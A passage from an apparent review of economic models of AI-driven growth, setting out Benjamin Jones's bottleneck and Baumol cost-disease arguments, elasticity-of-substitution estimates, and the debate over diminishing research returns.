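Benjamin Jones argues that bottlenecks limit the gains from faster research at two levels. Within each field, the tasks that AI can't do limit progress, as in his model of a laboratory. The fields that progress slowly then limit the whole economy, because people need what all the fields produce. Economists call this second effect Baumol's cost disease. As manufactured goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on services such as teaching and nursing, where productivity rises slowly.

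Suppose AI raises productivity growth to 10 percent a year in half of the economy, while the other half stays at 1 percent. Overall growth starts at 5.5 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is one half, spending and workers gradually move to the slow half. Overall growth falls to about 3.6 percent after twenty years and 1.9 percent after fifty, even though the fast half has not slowed. Speeding up a few fields tenfold would therefore not speed up the whole economy tenfold in the long run. Benjamin Jones thinks health works similarly. A cure for cancer would leave people exposed to heart disease, dementia and other causes of death and disability, so a large gain in lifespan requires progress against many diseases.

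He does not conclude that the gains would be small. If AI raised growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's level instead of about 15 times. Raising growth by this much would take far less automation than raising it tenfold.

### Assumption and evidence

The optimistic and sceptical results differ most clearly in the elasticity of substitution they assume. An elasticity of 1 makes Davidson and colleagues' condition easy to calculate, but the available estimates are lower. Demirer and colleagues found 0.25 in software development, Benjamin Jones infers about 0.5 from research teams, and Epoch cites an estimate of 0.7 for American factories. None of these estimates measures how well AI can replace people across the economy, but they all support the sceptical results. The 13 percent threshold is therefore best read as the threshold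 if there were no bottlenecks.

The disagreement about diminishing returns is over evidence, and it is narrower than the results suggest. Almeida and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues both rely on Bloom and colleagues' estimates, and changing a single value of β from 0.2 to 0.4 can decide whether growth explodes. Better data on how research effort improves chips and software could reduce this uncertainty, although past data cannot rule out that β will rise.

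Epoch doubts that research would be the main channel for faster growth, but it expects the broad automation of labour to accelerate growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate, because a larger economy allows more reinvestment and more learning from production. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of the extreme case, in which machines do all production and can therefore build more machines. In that case, labour no longer limits output, even if research is no faster than before.

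Evidence is most limited on how quickly AI will take over new tasks outside computing. Davidson and colleagues answer the bottleneck objection by assuming AI will do so fast enough, but Benjamin Jones doubts it will in fields that depend on experiments. Anthropic's figures show rapid automation of its own research, but an AI laboratory is one of the easiest places to automate. Comparable figures for chip factories, hospitals and building sites would be much better evidence about the economy as a whole.
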